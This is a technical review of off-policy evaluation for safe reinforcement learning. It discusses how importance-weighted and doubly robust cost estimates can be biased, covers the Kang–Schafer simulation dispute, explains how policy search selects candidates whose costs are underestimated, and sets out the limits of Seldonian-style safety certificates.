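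Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill give an example with exact weights in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*. Half of all runs last two steps and half last 80, and the old policy chooses between two actions at random. The new policy takes the second action 99% of the time. That action earns 1 per step in long runs and nothing in short ones. Running the new policy gave a median value of 39.52, but the median importance-weighted estimate was 0.010, almost exactly what the policy earns in the short runs. A typical long run contains about 40 uses of each action and has a weight of around 10^−56, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate. If these rewards were costs, a policy that did harm at almost every step of its long runs would appear nearly harmless.

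Two standard adjustments, per-decision weighting and self-normalised weighting, do not remove the exponential growth. Per-decision weighting multiplies each step's cost by only the weights up to that step. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error of per-decision weighting can still grow as fast as 2^H for runs of H steps. The paper also shows that self-normalised weighting can need on the order of 2^H runs to reduce its error by a constant factor. In the Doroudi example, self-normalisation raised the median estimate only from 0.010 to 0.020.

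Occupancy ratios help much more in long runs. Liu and colleagues proved that with these ratios the variance grows at most with the square of the number of steps, if the ratios are bounded and the analysts know them exactly. In short runs, the ratios can increase the variance. In one of Liu and colleagues' two-step problems, it was 0.23 with whole-run weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with occupancy ratios.

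Occupancy ratios also don't make rare states appear more often in the sample. In another of their examples, the old policy starts by choosing one of two chains at random, while the new policy always takes the first. Even with perfect ratios, each run gives an estimate of either zero or twice the true value. If the old policy had entered the first chain in only 1% of runs, 99% of runs would give zero.

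Mehrabi and Wager study cases where the ratio has no upper limit, such as a new policy that brings more customers into a queue. Suppose the old policy keeps a simple queue's server busy 50% of the time and the new one 80%. At a queue length of 20, the ratio is about 4,800. Its variance is infinite because long queues are so much more common under the new policy, but a standard error computed from any actual file would be finite. Mehrabi and Wager prove that, for problems of this kind, no method can guarantee that errors shrink at the usual rate as data accumulate.

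### When most estimates are too high

Exact weights make most estimates too low in some settings, but not in all. Kouw and Loog (2018) report frequent underestimates and rare, large overestimates in the experiment and conclusion of *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, although their abstract describes overestimates in most data sets and large underestimates in a few.

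The experiment estimated the error of a fixed linear classifier. The data came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75, while the distribution of interest had a standard deviation of 1, so unusual inputs were too rare in the data and had the largest weights. The experiment used 10,000 data sets of each size. With two records per data set, the smallest size, about twice as many estimates fell below the average as above it. With 32 or more, the imbalance had almost disappeared. The weights in this experiment were mild, and the two-action example needs thousands of records before its imbalance becomes similarly small.

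They add that the skew reverses if the data are more spread out than the distribution of interest. If the data had a standard deviation of 1.33, no weight could exceed 1.33, and the median weight would be 1.12, above the average of 1. Most records would then count for slightly more than average and a few for much less. In a safety check, this would mean that the old policy tried the dangerous actions more widely than the new one will. Such data are useful, but careful organisations rarely have them. Even with such data, rare accidents can keep the estimate skewed upwards, because the skewness depends on the weight multiplied by the cost, and most records have a cost of zero.

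For the doubly robust estimate, the direction depends on the model's errors on the rare records with large weights. Suppose the old policy took A in only 0.1% of cases, so its weight is 500. About 82% of files with 200 records then contain no use of A, and the estimate depends entirely on the model. If the model predicts 0.02 for A, the estimate in these files is 0.01, and the policy passes. If the model predicts 0.38, the estimate is 0.19, and the policy fails. In that case, a single harmless use of A would lower the estimate from 0.19 to −0.76, a rare and very large underestimate.

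## Two wrong models: the simulation evidence and the dispute over it

If nobody stored the old policy's probabilities, analysts have to estimate the weights as well as the cost model, and both can be somewhat wrong. Kang and Schafer simulated this situation in 2007 with two models that most analysts would have accepted. Combining the two models gave a much worse estimate than using the outcome model alone. Four published comments and a rejoinder followed.

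### The experiment

The task was to estimate the average of an outcome y when about half the outcomes were missing. This is like evaluating a new policy that always takes one action, using records in which the old policy took that action about half the time. The weight of an observed outcome is 1 divided by the probability of observing it.

Each unit had four hidden variables, z₁ to z₄, which were independent and followed a standard normal distribution. They determined both the outcome and the log-odds of observing it:

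y = 210 + 27.4·z₁ + 13.7·(z₂ + z₃ + z₄) + noise

log-odds = −z₁ + 0.5·z₂ − 0.25·z₃ − 0.1·z₄

The true average is 210. High outcomes were more likely to be missing, so the observed outcomes averaged 200 and the missing ones 220.

An analyst who saw the hidden variables could have fitted both models correctly. Kang and Schafer showed the analyst only distorted versions of them:

exp(z₁/2), z₂/(1 + exp(z₁)) + 10, (z₁·z₃/25 + 0.6)³ and (z₂ + z₄ + 20)²

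The natural choices were a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the probability of observing it. Both were now wrong, but not grossly. Each model's predictions (log-odds, for the logistic regression) correlated at about 0.9 with those of the right model.

The table shows the results over 1,000 samples of each size when both models were wrong. "Regression alone" is the model-only estimate, and the last four rows combine the same two models in other ways.

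| Method | Bias, 200 units | Bias, 1,000 units | Root mean squared error, 1,000 units | Median absolute error, 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | −0.57 | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighting alone (self-normalised) | 1.58 | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Standard doubly robust estimate | −5.12 | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Regression fitted with the weights | −2.20 | −2.99 | 3.33 | 2.98 |
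| Regression with probability bands as features | −1.27 | −1.49 | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| Averages within bands of probability and prediction | −2.00 | −2.10 | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| Regression with the inverse probability as a feature | −4,236 | −7,527 | 230,000 | 5.75 |

The standard estimate did well when only one model was wrong. With 1,000 units, its bias was 0.06 when the regression was wrong and −0.02 when the weights were wrong.

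### Why more data made the estimate worse

Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation and examined the most extreme samples. In one sample of 1,000 units, a single observed unit caused the standard doubly robust estimate to be −2,213. The true probability of observing that unit was 1 in 38.7, but the logistic regression estimated it as 1 in 17,068, so the unit's weight was 441 times too large.

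Regression alone gave 205.78 in that sample. The regression must have overpredicted one unit's outcome by about 140 for that unit, with its weight of 17,068, to pull the estimate down to −2,213. Robins and colleagues write that the predictions for such units were too low, but underprediction would have pushed the estimate up. An overprediction also fits the residual plots Kang and Schafer later published, which show the regression overpredicting at both extremes.

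The distortion of z₁ accounts for both errors. Because exp(z₁/2) rises faster and faster, models that are linear in it overshoot when z₁ is large. The regression then predicts outcomes that are much too high, and the logistic regression predicts probabilities that are much too low, which makes the weights too large. The correction multiplies an overprediction by a weight that is too large, so it subtracts too much, as in the bottom right corner of the earlier sign table.

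Robins and colleagues attribute the larger error with 1,000 units to two extreme samples. Without those two, the variance in their simulation fell from 6,854 to 890, which was still well above the 146 with 200 units. The bias would still have been about −11, compared with −4.90 with 200 units. The median absolute error in Kang and Schafer's results also rose, from 3.54 to 5.32, and two samples out of 1,000 can hardly affect a median.

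A more general reason is that the estimated weights grow roughly like exp(k·exp(z₁/2)) for some positive k, while the normal density of z₁ shrinks only like exp(−z₁²/2). The average weight under the wrong model is therefore infinite, and the estimate does not converge to a finite value. Larger samples are more likely to include an observed unit with a very large z₁. Such units also make the simulated averages unstable. With the same settings, Kang and Schafer found a bias of −21.03, while Robins and colleagues found −13.91.

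Ordinary diagnostics gave little sign that the models were wrong. In a sample of 200 units, the regression explained 81% of the variance in the observed outcomes, and its residuals showed no obvious outliers and little curvature. A standard test of the logistic regression's form found no significant problem (p = 0.20). These checks depend mostly on typical units, but the damage came from a region with very few observed outcomes.

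Robins and colleagues found that, in a typical repetition, the largest estimated weight was 80 among units with observed outcomes but 1,800 among units without. The largest weights therefore usually had no effect, except when a sample included an observed unit from the same region. A less common check, plotting the regression's residuals against the estimated log-odds, did reveal a problem. Kang and Schafer's plot showed that the predictions were slightly too low in the middle and slightly too high at the extremes.

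### Was the example chosen to be hard?

Robins and colleagues attributed the success of regression alone to "unusual luck" or "cherry-picking". To test this, they kept the same population and the same wrong formulas but swapped which outcomes were observed and which were missing. The table shows their results for 1,000 units.

| Method | Bias, original | Bias, swapped | Root mean squared error, swapped |
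|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | −0.83 | 4.97 | 5.16 |
| Weighting alone (not normalised) | 38.97 | 0.39 | 2.54 |
| Weighting alone (self-normalised) | 4.81 | 3.68 | 3.97 |
| Standard doubly robust estimate | −13.91 | 3.07 | 3.40 |
| Regression fitted with the weights | −2.98 | 2.81 | 3.14 |

After the swap, regression alone had a larger error than every doubly robust method they tried. Simple weighting without normalisation, one of the worst methods in the original simulation, had the smallest error. The doubly robust estimates were now too high instead of too low.

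In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied choosing the example to favour regression. They had modelled it on a study of dieting and body mass index among adolescents, and had decided in advance how well the regression should predict, how the estimated probabilities should be distributed and how wrong each model should be. Finding an example that met these criteria took considerable trial and error. They had expected the doubly robust methods to perform best, and when none did, they were tempted to look for another example but decided this would be cherry-picking.

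They also showed that the regression had done well because its errors almost cancelled among the missing outcomes, not because it was nearly correct. It underpredicted strongly in the middle and overpredicted at the extremes. After the swap, it overpredicted the missing outcomes across the whole range, so the errors no longer cancelled.

Part of the dispute was about advice from 2005, when Bang and Robins recommended doubly robust estimates for routine use. Robins and colleagues replied that the recommendation was never meant for highly variable weights, and cited a warning that Robins and Wang had published in 2000. Kang and Schafer answered that the 2005 paper neither repeated nor cited the warning.

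Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, took a middle position. In their experience, a few small estimated probabilities are enough to spoil a doubly robust estimate. But they pointed out that an example could equally well be built in which the missing region ruins the regression instead.

In *Comment*, Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007) suspected that the logistic regression was at fault and replaced it with boosted trees, which combine many simple step functions. The trees' predicted probabilities stay fairly flat at the edges of the data, so extreme weights are less common. With logistic regression, the standard doubly robust estimate had 51 times the root mean squared error of regression alone. With boosted trees, the ratio was 0.9, and it fell to 0.6 when they added an interaction between z₁ and z₂ to the true outcome. Kang and Schafer objected that this comparison allowed a flexible model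 for the weights but not for the outcome. They argued that an analyst would have found the interaction in the data, and that adding it to the regression removed nearly all of the bias.

None of the replies showed that the standard estimate is safe when estimated probabilities are close to zero. But the swapped simulation shows that analysts cannot count on regression alone to do better.

### Other ways to combine the two models

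Most of the alternatives limit how far one unit can move the estimate. Robins and colleagues prefer forms whose estimates always stay within the range of possible outcomes. If y were a yes-or-no outcome, one positive unit with a weight of 17,000 in a sample of 1,000 would give a weighted average above 17, which is impossible for a probability.

One such form fits the regression with the estimated weights and averages its predictions. The correction is then exactly zero, so it cannot become very large. In Kang and Schafer's simulation, this reduced the root mean squared error from 157.21 to 3.33.

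Adding the estimated probabilities to the regression as five bands reduced the error further, to 2.10. Tsiatis and Davidian note that this method is doubly robust only under an extra assumption about how the average outcome varies with the probability. In the rejoinder, Kang and Schafer replaced the bands with a piecewise linear curve and applied it to the swapped simulation. This version had a smaller error than any doubly robust method Robins and colleagues had reported for that simulation, though its bias was still 2.40.

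Using the inverse probability itself as a feature, a form Bang and Robins had discussed in 2005, gave very poor results. Robins and colleagues explain that the regression is fitted to units where this feature reaches about 80 and then has to extrapolate to 1,800. They add that this method is an example of targeted maximum likelihood, a popular family of doubly robust methods. Li (2020), in *Comment*, warns that this family can also show bias and excess variability when overlap is poor.

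### From missing outcomes to a cost limit

A smaller error does not always prevent a false pass. Suppose y were a cost with a limit of 208, which the true average of 210 violates. If the estimates are roughly normal, the policy would pass in about 75% of samples of 1,000 units under regression fitted with the weights, and in about 22% under regression alone. In the swapped simulation, it would almost never pass under regression fitted with the weights. The downward error is therefore specific to one arrangement of the data and is not a general property of doubly robust estimates.

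The false pass in the two-action example arises differently, from a weight that is too small, and this matters for the choice of remedy. Capping the weight of 17,068 at 50 would have reduced that unit's effect on the estimate from about −2,400 to about −7, but in the two-action example a cap causes the false pass.

Tsiatis and Davidian suggest a hybrid that uses the regression alone wherever the estimated probability is below some threshold. The hybrid would have protected Kang and Schafer's estimate from extreme weights. In the two-action example, any threshold above 1% would remove the correction for action A and leave the estimate at 0.01.

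The simulation also used a continuous outcome rather than a rare event. The analyst observed about half of the values, and the hidden variables explained nearly all of the variation. Rare accidents add the sampling problems described in the previous section. On the other hand, a system that stores its probabilities has the right weights, and with those weights the standard estimate had almost no bias in the simulation.

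One badly measured variable made both models wrong about the same units, as the missing time of day did in the day-and-night example, and the usual diagnostics looked good. In *Comment*, Tan (2007) says that a regression extrapolates implicitly, whereas large weights make the uncertainty explicit. Kang and Schafer recount in the rejoinder that Tan changed one of the distorted variables so that the regression explained about 99% of the variance in the observed outcomes. The missing outcomes still turned sharply away from the regression's predictions where the probability of observing them was low. The straight line fitted to accidents at low speeds failed in the same way.

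### When two wrong models beat weighting alone

Waernbaum and Pazzagli derived general conditions for comparing the methods. In the notation for a single decision, let r = ŵ/w be the weight in use divided by the true weight, and define

T = E_π[ (r − 1) · c̄(x,a) ] and P = E_π[ (r − 1) · ĉ(x,a) ]

Plain weighting has an average error of T, and the doubly robust estimate has an average error of T − P. The doubly robust estimate is therefore closer to the truth exactly when P lies between 0 and 2T. The condition given earlier, |P| < 2|T|, is necessary, and it is also sufficient if P and T have the same sign. Their signs never differ when the weights are capped and the costs and predictions are non-negative.

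Self-normalised weighting is harder to beat. The condition is then

|T − P| < |cov(r, c̄)| / E_π[r]

where the right side is the size of the self-normalised estimate's error. In the two-action example with a weight of 10, the right side is 0.067. The doubly robust estimate is better only if the model predicts between about 0.033 and 0.367 for A. It predicts 0.02, so self-normalised weighting is slightly more accurate.

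In simulations with up to 5,000 units, Waernbaum and Pazzagli left squared terms out of both models and, in one design, also used the wrong functional form. The doubly robust estimate had the smallest mean squared error, though self-normalised weighting was nearly as good with 5,000 units. Their theory requires the estimated probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1, so it does not cover Kang and Schafer's simulation. It also includes no comparison of the doubly robust estimate with regression alone.

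By the error formula, the correction improves on the model if the model's errors all have the same sign and every weight is between zero and twice its true value. Capped weights meet the second requirement, but a weight 441 times too large does not.

### Later tests

The value of double robustness is still in question. A commenter on the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) was unsure what to do with the property, since in reality both assumptions are false.

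Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, tested how much overlap matters. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each setting. The main results are for datasets of 500 people with a true treatment effect of 1. To make both models wrong, they replaced one variable with its square. About 40% of people received the treatment in the results shown in the table, except in the last row, where about 10% did.

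| Setting | Share with a treatment probability below 5% or above 95% | Bias, doubly robust | Bias, regression alone | Root mean squared error, doubly robust / regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% treated, good overlap | 0% | −0.33 | −0.37 | 0.36 / 0.40 |
| 40% treated, poor overlap | 36% | −0.98 | −1.08 | 1.07 / 1.09 |
| 10% treated, poor overlap | 68% | −0.78 | −0.99 | 1.48 / 1.13 |

The doubly robust estimate was slightly less biased than regression alone, and no result was as extreme as Kang and Schafer's. But with poor overlap, both methods missed most or all of the effect. The estimates were too low because the simulation made people with low outcomes more likely to receive the treatment.

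A correct model for the weights did not always make the estimate more accurate. In the last setting, the doubly robust estimate had a root mean squared error of 4.06 when only the outcome model was wrong, compared with 1.48 when both models were wrong. Yang and colleagues explain that a wrong model for the weights can happen to produce less extreme weights.

They recommend considering a narrower population when overlap is poor, such as by dropping people whose estimated probabilities are close to 0 or 1. With both models wrong, this reduced the bias from −0.78 to −0.38 in the last setting, but only from −0.98 to −0.84 in the one above it. The treatment effect was the same for everyone, so dropping people did not change the effect being estimated. In a safety check, dropping cases could change the result being estimated, because the dropped cases would be the ones where the old policy rarely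 took the new policy's action. In the two-action example, dropping action A would remove all the harm.

For decision policies, neither Su and colleagues' bandit experiments nor Kim and colleagues' tests on sequential robot tasks reported the direction of the errors.

In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied bandit problems from health care in which experts fill gaps in the records by predicting the outcomes of actions that nobody took. These predictions may be wrong, which introduces a different source of error. They proved that the doubly robust estimate remains right on average if analysts use the predictions only to fit the outcome model. If the predictions also enter the weighted correction, their errors bias the estimate. The analysis assumes exact weights, so it does not test two wrong models in Kang and Schafer's sense. Experiments on simulated and real health data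 also favoured using the predictions only to fit the outcome model.

In the two-action example, suppose experts believe that A costs 0.02, and analysts add a prediction for the untaken action to every record, giving it the same weight as the recorded outcome. If the analysts include these predictions in the correction, the estimate averages about 0.011 and the policy passes. If they use the predictions only to fit the model, the estimate averages 0.10, which is the true value.

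## How searching for a policy selects underestimated costs

So far the analysts have judged a single policy, chosen before anyone looked at the records. Organisations more often search for a policy by comparing many candidates or running a learning algorithm that tries thousands. They keep the candidate with the highest reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. A candidate can pass because its true cost is within the limit or because its cost is underestimated, and a wider search finds more underestimated candidates.

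### The winner of a search

Suppose a safety check lets a violating policy pass 5% of the time. If analysts check 50 violating policies and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 fail the check is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 92%.

Ranking by reward makes this worse. A cost limit matters mostly where harmful actions increase reward, so violating candidates will often get more reward than safe ones. If all 50 violating candidates get more reward than any safe candidate, the search picks a violating policy 92% of the time, however many safe ones it considers.

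The selected policy's estimated cost can be far too low even if every candidate's estimate is right on average. Suppose all 50 candidates have a true cost of 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. Each estimate then has about a 5% chance of falling below the limit of 0.05, but the lowest of the 50 averages only about 0.03.

Real candidates are rarely independent, because analysts judge them all on the same file. Fifty policies that take action A about half the time all depend on the same few records of A. They nearly all pass or nearly all fail together, so the chance that at least one falsely passes stays close to 5%. That chance rises towards 92% when the candidates take different risky actions, because each estimate then depends on its own few records.

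### What a second file removes

Analysts can keep some records out of the search and test only the winner on them. A violating winner then has a 5% chance of passing the second test, regardless of the first result, and the overall chance of a false pass falls to 0.92 × 0.05, or about 4.6%. The protection weakens if the analysts reuse those records after a failure. If they test every candidate that passed the first check, the chance that at least one violating policy passes both is 1 − (1 − 0.05²)^50, or about 12%.

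A second file helps because its noise is unrelated to the first file's, but it does not correct errors that both checks share, such as those from using the same cost model or the same ceiling on the weights. Suppose A earns more reward than B in the two-action example, and an algorithm chooses how often to take A. The limit allows A in at most 25% of decisions. The analysts use the doubly robust estimate with a predicted cost of 0.02 for A and a ceiling of 10 on the weights.

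| Share of decisions that take A | True cost | Average estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.010 | 0.010 | Policy passes |
| 10% | 0.020 | 0.020 | Policy passes |
| 25% | 0.050 | 0.023 | Policy passes |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.028 | False pass |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.038 | False pass |

While A's share is at most 10%, its true weight is at most 10, so the ceiling has no effect and the estimate is right on average. Beyond that, each extra percentage point of A adds 0.002 to the true cost but only 0.0002 to the estimate. Every possible policy passes, so the search ends with a policy that always takes A, whose true cost is four times the limit. A second file of any size gives the same estimate, 0.038. Tests on policies close to the old one would not reveal the problem either, because the estimate is accurate there.

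Refitting the cost model to the second file would not help if the new model had the same penalty or lacked the same feature.

### Inside a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm makes this kind of selection in many small steps. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how. While the price λ on cost is above zero, each update moves the policy towards actions with a low predicted cost. Even if the errors in these predictions average zero, the lowest of several predictions is too low on average:

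E[ minₐ ( Q(s,a) + noise ) ] ≤ minₐ Q(s,a)

where Q is the true cumulative cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cumulative cost of 10, and each prediction is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The lower of the two is 9.8 three times out of four and 10.2 otherwise, which averages 9.9.

The critic then uses this underestimate as part of its target for the previous step, where the policy again favours the lower prediction. If every step adds a new underestimate of 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the errors add up to 0.99 × 0.1/0.01 = 9.9. The critic would predict a cumulative cost of about 0.1 instead of 10. This extreme case assumes that the actions are equally costly everywhere and that the policy always takes the one with the lower prediction. Real algorithms also optimise for reward and change the policy gradually.

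*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* extends the argument to gradual policy changes. If an algorithm takes a small enough step towards lower predicted cost, the critic underestimates the cost of the resulting policy. The argument assumes that the critic does not, on average, overestimate the cost of the policy that an update based on the true costs would have produced.

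If the true cost is above the limit but the estimate is below it, the algorithm also lowers λ when it should raise it. Once λ reaches zero, the algorithm maximises reward alone.

An online algorithm, which runs its policy as it learns, can correct an underestimated cost. The policy takes the action whose cost is underestimated, accidents follow, and the critic learns from them. Fixed records provide no new accidents to learn from, so the underestimate can last until the organisation deploys the policy.

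### Early evidence and the use of upper bounds

In *COptiDICE*, Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) studied learning a policy from fixed records. When they required the estimated cost to stay within the limit, the resulting policies often exceeded the limit in the simulator. They then constrained an upper bound on the cost instead. The algorithm computes this bound by reweighting the records to make the estimated cost as high as possible. The reweighted records must stay within a set distance of the original records and satisfy the flow condition on how often the policy visits each state. Allowing a larger distance makes the bound more cautious.

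The test used 10,000 random problems, each with 50 states, four actions and a limit of 0.1 on the average cost per step. Each dataset held between 10 and 2,000 runs of an old policy whose average cost per step was 0.09 in one version of the test and 0.11 in the other.

One comparison method fitted a model of the whole problem to the file and computed the best policy for that model. With very small files, this policy far exceeded the limit and earned no more than the old policy. Lee and colleagues explain that it exploited states and actions that the file had little information about.

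Penalising departures from the recorded behaviour reduced violations when the old policy was within the limit, but made them more likely when the old policy exceeded it. In the second case, only the method with the upper bound generally satisfied the constraint.

Lee and colleagues also used four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each step that broke a safety condition had a cost of 1, and the limit was an average of 0.1 or 0.3 per step. In the main test, 80% of the recorded episodes satisfied the limit. The version that constrained the plain cost estimate still often violated the limit, and constraining the upper bound instead made violations less common. The paper plots costs as curves averaged over five runs and doesn't give violation rates.

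The method's upper bound can only give more weight to costs that are in the file. If a small file happens to contain no accidents, every recorded cost is zero, so the bound is zero under any reweighting. The method also keeps its occupancy ratios fixed while it computes the bound, so it doesn't correct a ratio that is too small.

Wu and colleagues measured the underestimation in SAC-Lag, an algorithm that learns online but reuses records from earlier versions of its policy. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both example tasks, the predictions were far too low and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

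Their remedy trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting points, and uses the average prediction plus k times the standard deviation as an upper bound on the cost. They used four critics for simulated running robots and six for navigation tasks, usually with k = 0.5. They also added a penalty that steadies training near the limit. When they removed the upper bound by setting k to zero, violations became much more common. On two tasks where a robot has to press the right button, the policy never settled within the limit.

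The upper bound was less effective when costs were sparse. On one of the button tasks, it did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from so few costs. Critics trained on the same data can also make the same error. If all of them predict 0.02 for action A, their standard deviation is zero and the upper bound is also 0.02.

Wu and colleagues then tried the method on an advertising platform, with 204.8 million bids from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The platform updated its bidding policy once a week, and the constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. In the fourth week, the violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. Advertisers' total payments, which the platform wanted to maximise, were more than twice those under the best of the other methods. The test compared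 complete algorithms, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the upper bound.

### Newer methods that learn online

Algorithms that don't reuse old records can also underestimate costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias* measured the same gap in two of them, CPO and PID Lagrangian, which learn only from runs of their current policy. Across several tasks, the critics' predictions were consistently lower than the true cost, calculated as the average over 1,000 episodes.

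The paper's remedy, called MICE, stores states in which the policy recently incurred a cost, and adds a surcharge to the cost of similar states:

surcharge = √( Σ 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001) )

The sum covers the ten nearest stored states. Before rescaling, a state identical to all ten gets a surcharge of about 3.2, and a state at a distance of 1 from each gets 0.1. A second factor raises the surcharge when the critic's predictions have been too low in recent runs, and reduces it when they have been too high. The surcharge fades over training so that it does not permanently inflate the predicted cost.

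The experiments used a cost limit of 25 and ten million training steps, and repeated each test six times. On four tasks in which a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, the paper reports no violations during training. On four navigation tasks, violations fell significantly but did not disappear. The gap between predicted and true cost moved close to zero.

Adding a fixed amount to every cost worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Another comparison method trained two cost critics and used the higher prediction. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which the paper attributes to the two critics making similar errors.

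MICE has to visit dangerous states before it can store them, and it needs new runs to adjust the surcharge. For applications such as driving, where such visits are too risky, *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* suggests filling the memory from old datasets and using importance weights to correct for differences between policies. The surcharge would then depend on weights that may be wrong.

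*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) presents COX-Q, which also learns online but reuses older records. Its cost critics predict a range of possible cumulative costs instead of a single average, and drop part of that range to make the estimate more cautious. If five equally likely predictions are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, their average is 2, and dropping one of the zeros raises it to 2.5. COX-Q also uses the critics' uncertainty to guide exploration, and controls the costs incurred during data collection by adjusting how far the policy may explore. On speed-limit, navigation and driving tasks, the paper reports that COX-Q controlled costs during data collection and that its safety in tests was competitive with that of other methods.

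### Newer methods that learn from fixed records

In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combine two kinds of caution. They train a generative model to imitate the old policy and penalise the new policy for departing from it. They also train four cost critics and compare the limit with the critics' average prediction plus two standard deviations.

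The tests used recorded data from four simulated robots, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. The table shows costs in the simulator as multiples of that limit, so any value above 1 is a violation. BCQ-Lag is an earlier method that penalizes cost with an adjustable weight.

| Robot | Imitating the records | BCQ-Lag | COptiDICE | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4.36 | 8.40 | 11.41 | 0.89 |
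| HalfCheetah | 19.04 | 63.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 12.14 | 14.92 | 7.84 | 0.79 |
| Walker2d | 5.38 | 0.07 | 2.34 | 0.30 |

On three of the four robots, BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit by more than a policy that only imitated the records, even though BCQ-Lag was designed to stay within it. This would be expected if the search had favoured underestimated costs, but the experiment did not measure the critics' errors. COptiDICE also exceeded the limit on three robots despite its upper bound. Guo and colleagues' method stayed within the limit on all four, but they did not test it without the upper bound, so the penalty for departing from the old policy may account for much of the improvement.

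Guo and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost can exceed the old policy's by only a limited amount if the two policies are similar enough. The bound is too loose to be useful in most cases. If the largest cost per step is 1, γ is 0.99 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies is at most 0.01 in every state, the bound allows an increase of at least √0.02/0.01², or about 1,400, even though the cumulative cost can never exceed 100. Staying close to the old policy also doesn't ensure safety if the old policy was unsafe, as in these datasets.

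Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid a separate estimate of each policy's cost. The "online" in the title refers to how the algorithm adjusts λ; the policy still learns only from fixed records. The method combines reward r and cost c into a single number for each record:

r − λ · ( c − (1 − γ) · d )

With γ = 0.99, a cumulative limit d of 5 and λ = 10, a harmless step gains 0.5 and a step with an accident of cost 1 loses 9.5. An ordinary algorithm for learning from fixed records improves the policy for a few updates, and then a second algorithm chooses the next λ from a short list of values.

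Chemingui and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of recorded data, the method reliably kept costs within strict limits while earning high rewards. Two values of λ were enough for good results, and using more than five added little.

The method can still select underestimated costs, because it needs an estimate of each policy's combined reward. Chemingui and colleagues assume that this estimate is right on average for the policy the algorithm has just produced, but this assumption may not hold after a search. Suppose the estimate implied a cost of 0.02 for action A instead of 0.20. With λ = 10, a policy that always takes A would appear to gain 0.3 per decision from the cost term, when it should lose 1.5.

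## What a safety certificate guarantees when its cost estimate is wrong

A search for a new policy should end with a check on records that the search did not use. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) builds this check into a framework for designing learning algorithms. The user defines a measure of harm and chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance of the algorithm returning a policy that breaks the limit on harm. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that meets this requirement "Seldonian". A policy that passes the check has a kind of safety certificate, but the certificate relies on the cost estimate being right on average.

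### The test step by step

For a cost limit, the procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the records at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate policy, favouring policies that seem likely to pass the test.
3. Estimate the candidate's cost on the second part and compute an upper confidence bound on it.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at or below the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

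With Student's t-distribution, the upper bound is

U = estimate + t · s/√m

where m is the number of records in the second part, s is the standard deviation of the values that the estimate averages, and t is about 1.645 for a 95% bound on a large file. In the two-action example with 20,000 records and weights capped at 10, this bound was about 0.033, so the procedure would release a policy that costs twice the limit.

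An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the guarantee, so designers also have to make that answer as rare as they can. Thomas and colleagues note that the framework suits problems where an existing policy can stay in use, but may not suit those that require a new one.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any distribution of values within a known range, but it needs a lot of data. With exact weights, the values in the two-action example have a range of 50, so even a policy with an estimated cost of zero would need about 1.5 million test records to pass. The t-based bound needs far fewer records but assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, an assumption that can fail badly when the file contains few accidents. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximations "quasi-Seldonian" and warn that the results are "not real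 confidence bounds".

A more rigorous bound does not help if the estimate is wrong on average. Capping the weights at 10 shrinks the range to 10. The violating policy, whose estimate averages 0.028, then passes even Hoeffding's test once the second part has about 310,000 records.

### What the error rate covers

The error rate δ describes the algorithm, not any single policy. It bounds the probability that the algorithm releases a policy that violates the limit, taken over all the files the old policy might have produced. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also treat safety as a property of the learning algorithm.

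A δ of 5% limits the chance that a violating candidate passes, but more than 5% of released policies can still be unsafe. Suppose an organisation runs the procedure on 1,000 separate problems, and the candidate violates the limit in 990 of them. If 5% of the violating candidates pass, the organisation releases about 50 of them. Even if all ten safe candidates also pass, about five out of six released policies violate the limit.

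The error rate also covers only sampling noise. Let J* be the average of the estimate over all possible files, which is also the value it approaches as records accumulate. The gap between the true cost J and the upper bound U then has two parts:

J − U = (J − J*) + (J* − U)

J − J* is the estimate's shortfall, which comes from errors in the weights and the model. J* − U is sampling noise. A valid 95% bound keeps J* − U at or below zero in at least 95% of files but does nothing about J − J*. When a policy passes, the test therefore supports only the conclusion that

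J ≤ d + (J − J*)

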